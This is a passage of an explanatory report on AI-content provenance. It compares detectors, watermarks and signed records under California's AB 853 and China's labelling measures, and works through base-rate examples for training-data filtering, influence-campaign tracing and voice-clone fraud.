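Duties for other businesses begin later. AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* summarises a 2025 amendment that requires large platforms to detect provenance data and disclose it to users from 1 January 2027. The amendment also bars platforms from knowingly removing that data. Sites that host AI models for download will have to stop offering systems that don't comply, and from 2028 makers of cameras and phones will have to build in provenance records.

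These later duties could matter more than the checking tool. In the newsroom example, a missing record became informative only when most pictures from honest sources had one and platforms left it in place. The EU's code only encourages platforms to preserve records. Neither law can make people it doesn't cover mark anything, and already downloaded copies of open models will keep producing unmarked output.

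### China

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025. They require AI services to add visible labels to content that might mislead people and to put a hidden label in the file's metadata. They encourage digital watermarks but don't require them.

Platforms have to check the metadata of what users upload. If the metadata marks the content as AI-made, the platform tells viewers so. If the metadata has no such mark but the uploader declares the content AI-made, the platform labels it as possibly AI-made. If there is neither a mark nor a declaration but the platform finds other signs of AI generation, it labels the content as suspected AI-made.

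The last of these rules gives trace detectors a legal role that they don't have in Europe or California. The platform runs the detector, and the Measures don't require public access to it. An uploader can still learn from the labels by posting ten versions of a video and seeing which ones the platform marks as suspected. The Measures forbid maliciously removing or forging labels, or supplying tools for doing so, which may deter companies from selling such tools openly.

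### Which safety uses each method can support

Marks depend on somebody's cooperation, and the uses that people have in mind differ mainly in whose cooperation they need:

| Use | Who must cooperate for marks to work | Detector | Watermark | Signed record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling honest AI output | The AI company and its users | Unnecessary | Yes, especially for text | Yes, for files |
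| Filtering training data | AI companies | Yes, in bulk | Partly | Very little |
| Tracing influence campaigns | The people running the campaign | As a lead only | Against careless operators only | No |
| Stopping impersonation fraud | The person or organisation being impersonated | As a prompt for further checks | No | Yes, except in live conversation |

AI-made content is easiest to label when its makers want to disclose it. An advertising agency, for example, can leave the signed provenance records in its AI-made pictures. If a platform removes a record, a watermark can still show readers that the picture is AI-made. Adding a detector would only cause some human-made pictures to be wrongly flagged as AI-made.

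Developers filter AI-made text out of training data so that new models don't learn too much from the output of old ones. Most people who publish AI text online aren't trying to fool this filter, and a mistake affects only one page out of billions. Suppose a developer has a billion pages, 20% of them AI-made, and a detector that catches 80% of the AI pages and wrongly flags 1% of the human ones. Filtering leaves 792 million human pages and 40 million AI ones, which cuts the AI share from 20% to about 5%. The 8 million human pages lost may include a disproportionate amount of second-language writing, so the developer should check what the filter removes.

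Watermarks can help with this filtering, but each company's mark needs that company's detector, and rate limits could make a billion checks impractical. Someone who plants harmful pages to corrupt a model can train against an open filter or write the pages by hand, so a developer has to check pages for the harm itself rather than for AI authorship.

People running an influence campaign have every reason not to cooperate, and they can strip signed records and write with a model that doesn't watermark its text. Some will carelessly paste text straight from a commercial chatbot, and a watermark can catch them. But Uuk reports that the watermark on Claude's text carries no information about the user, so it can't link two accounts to one operator.

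A watermark can still provide a lead. If 5% of ordinary accounts post watermarked text, investigators would expect to find it on about 10 of 200 randomly chosen accounts. Finding it on 120 of 200 accounts that all promote the same story would justify a closer look at their payment details and the timing of their posts. A trace detector can support the same comparison if the campaign hasn't tuned its text to evade it.

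Signatures can protect against impersonation fraud without the criminal's cooperation, as long as the real person or organisation signs. If a company's finance department accepts payment instructions only with the director's valid signature, it will reject a cloned voice or fake video that lacks one. DMARC already works this way for email addresses. Criminals can still register a domain that resembles a bank's and authenticate it correctly, because people overlook small differences.

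A live phone call usually has no signature for the listener to check. Suppose a bank takes 100,000 calls a day, 10 of them from criminals using cloned voices, and runs a detector that wrongly flags 1% of real voices. It would get about 1,000 false alarms a day and at most 10 correct ones. That is tolerable if an alarm only means that staff call the customer back on a known number. The bank would be safer making that call before every large transfer, because a talented human mimic would pass the detector but couldn't answer the customer's phone.
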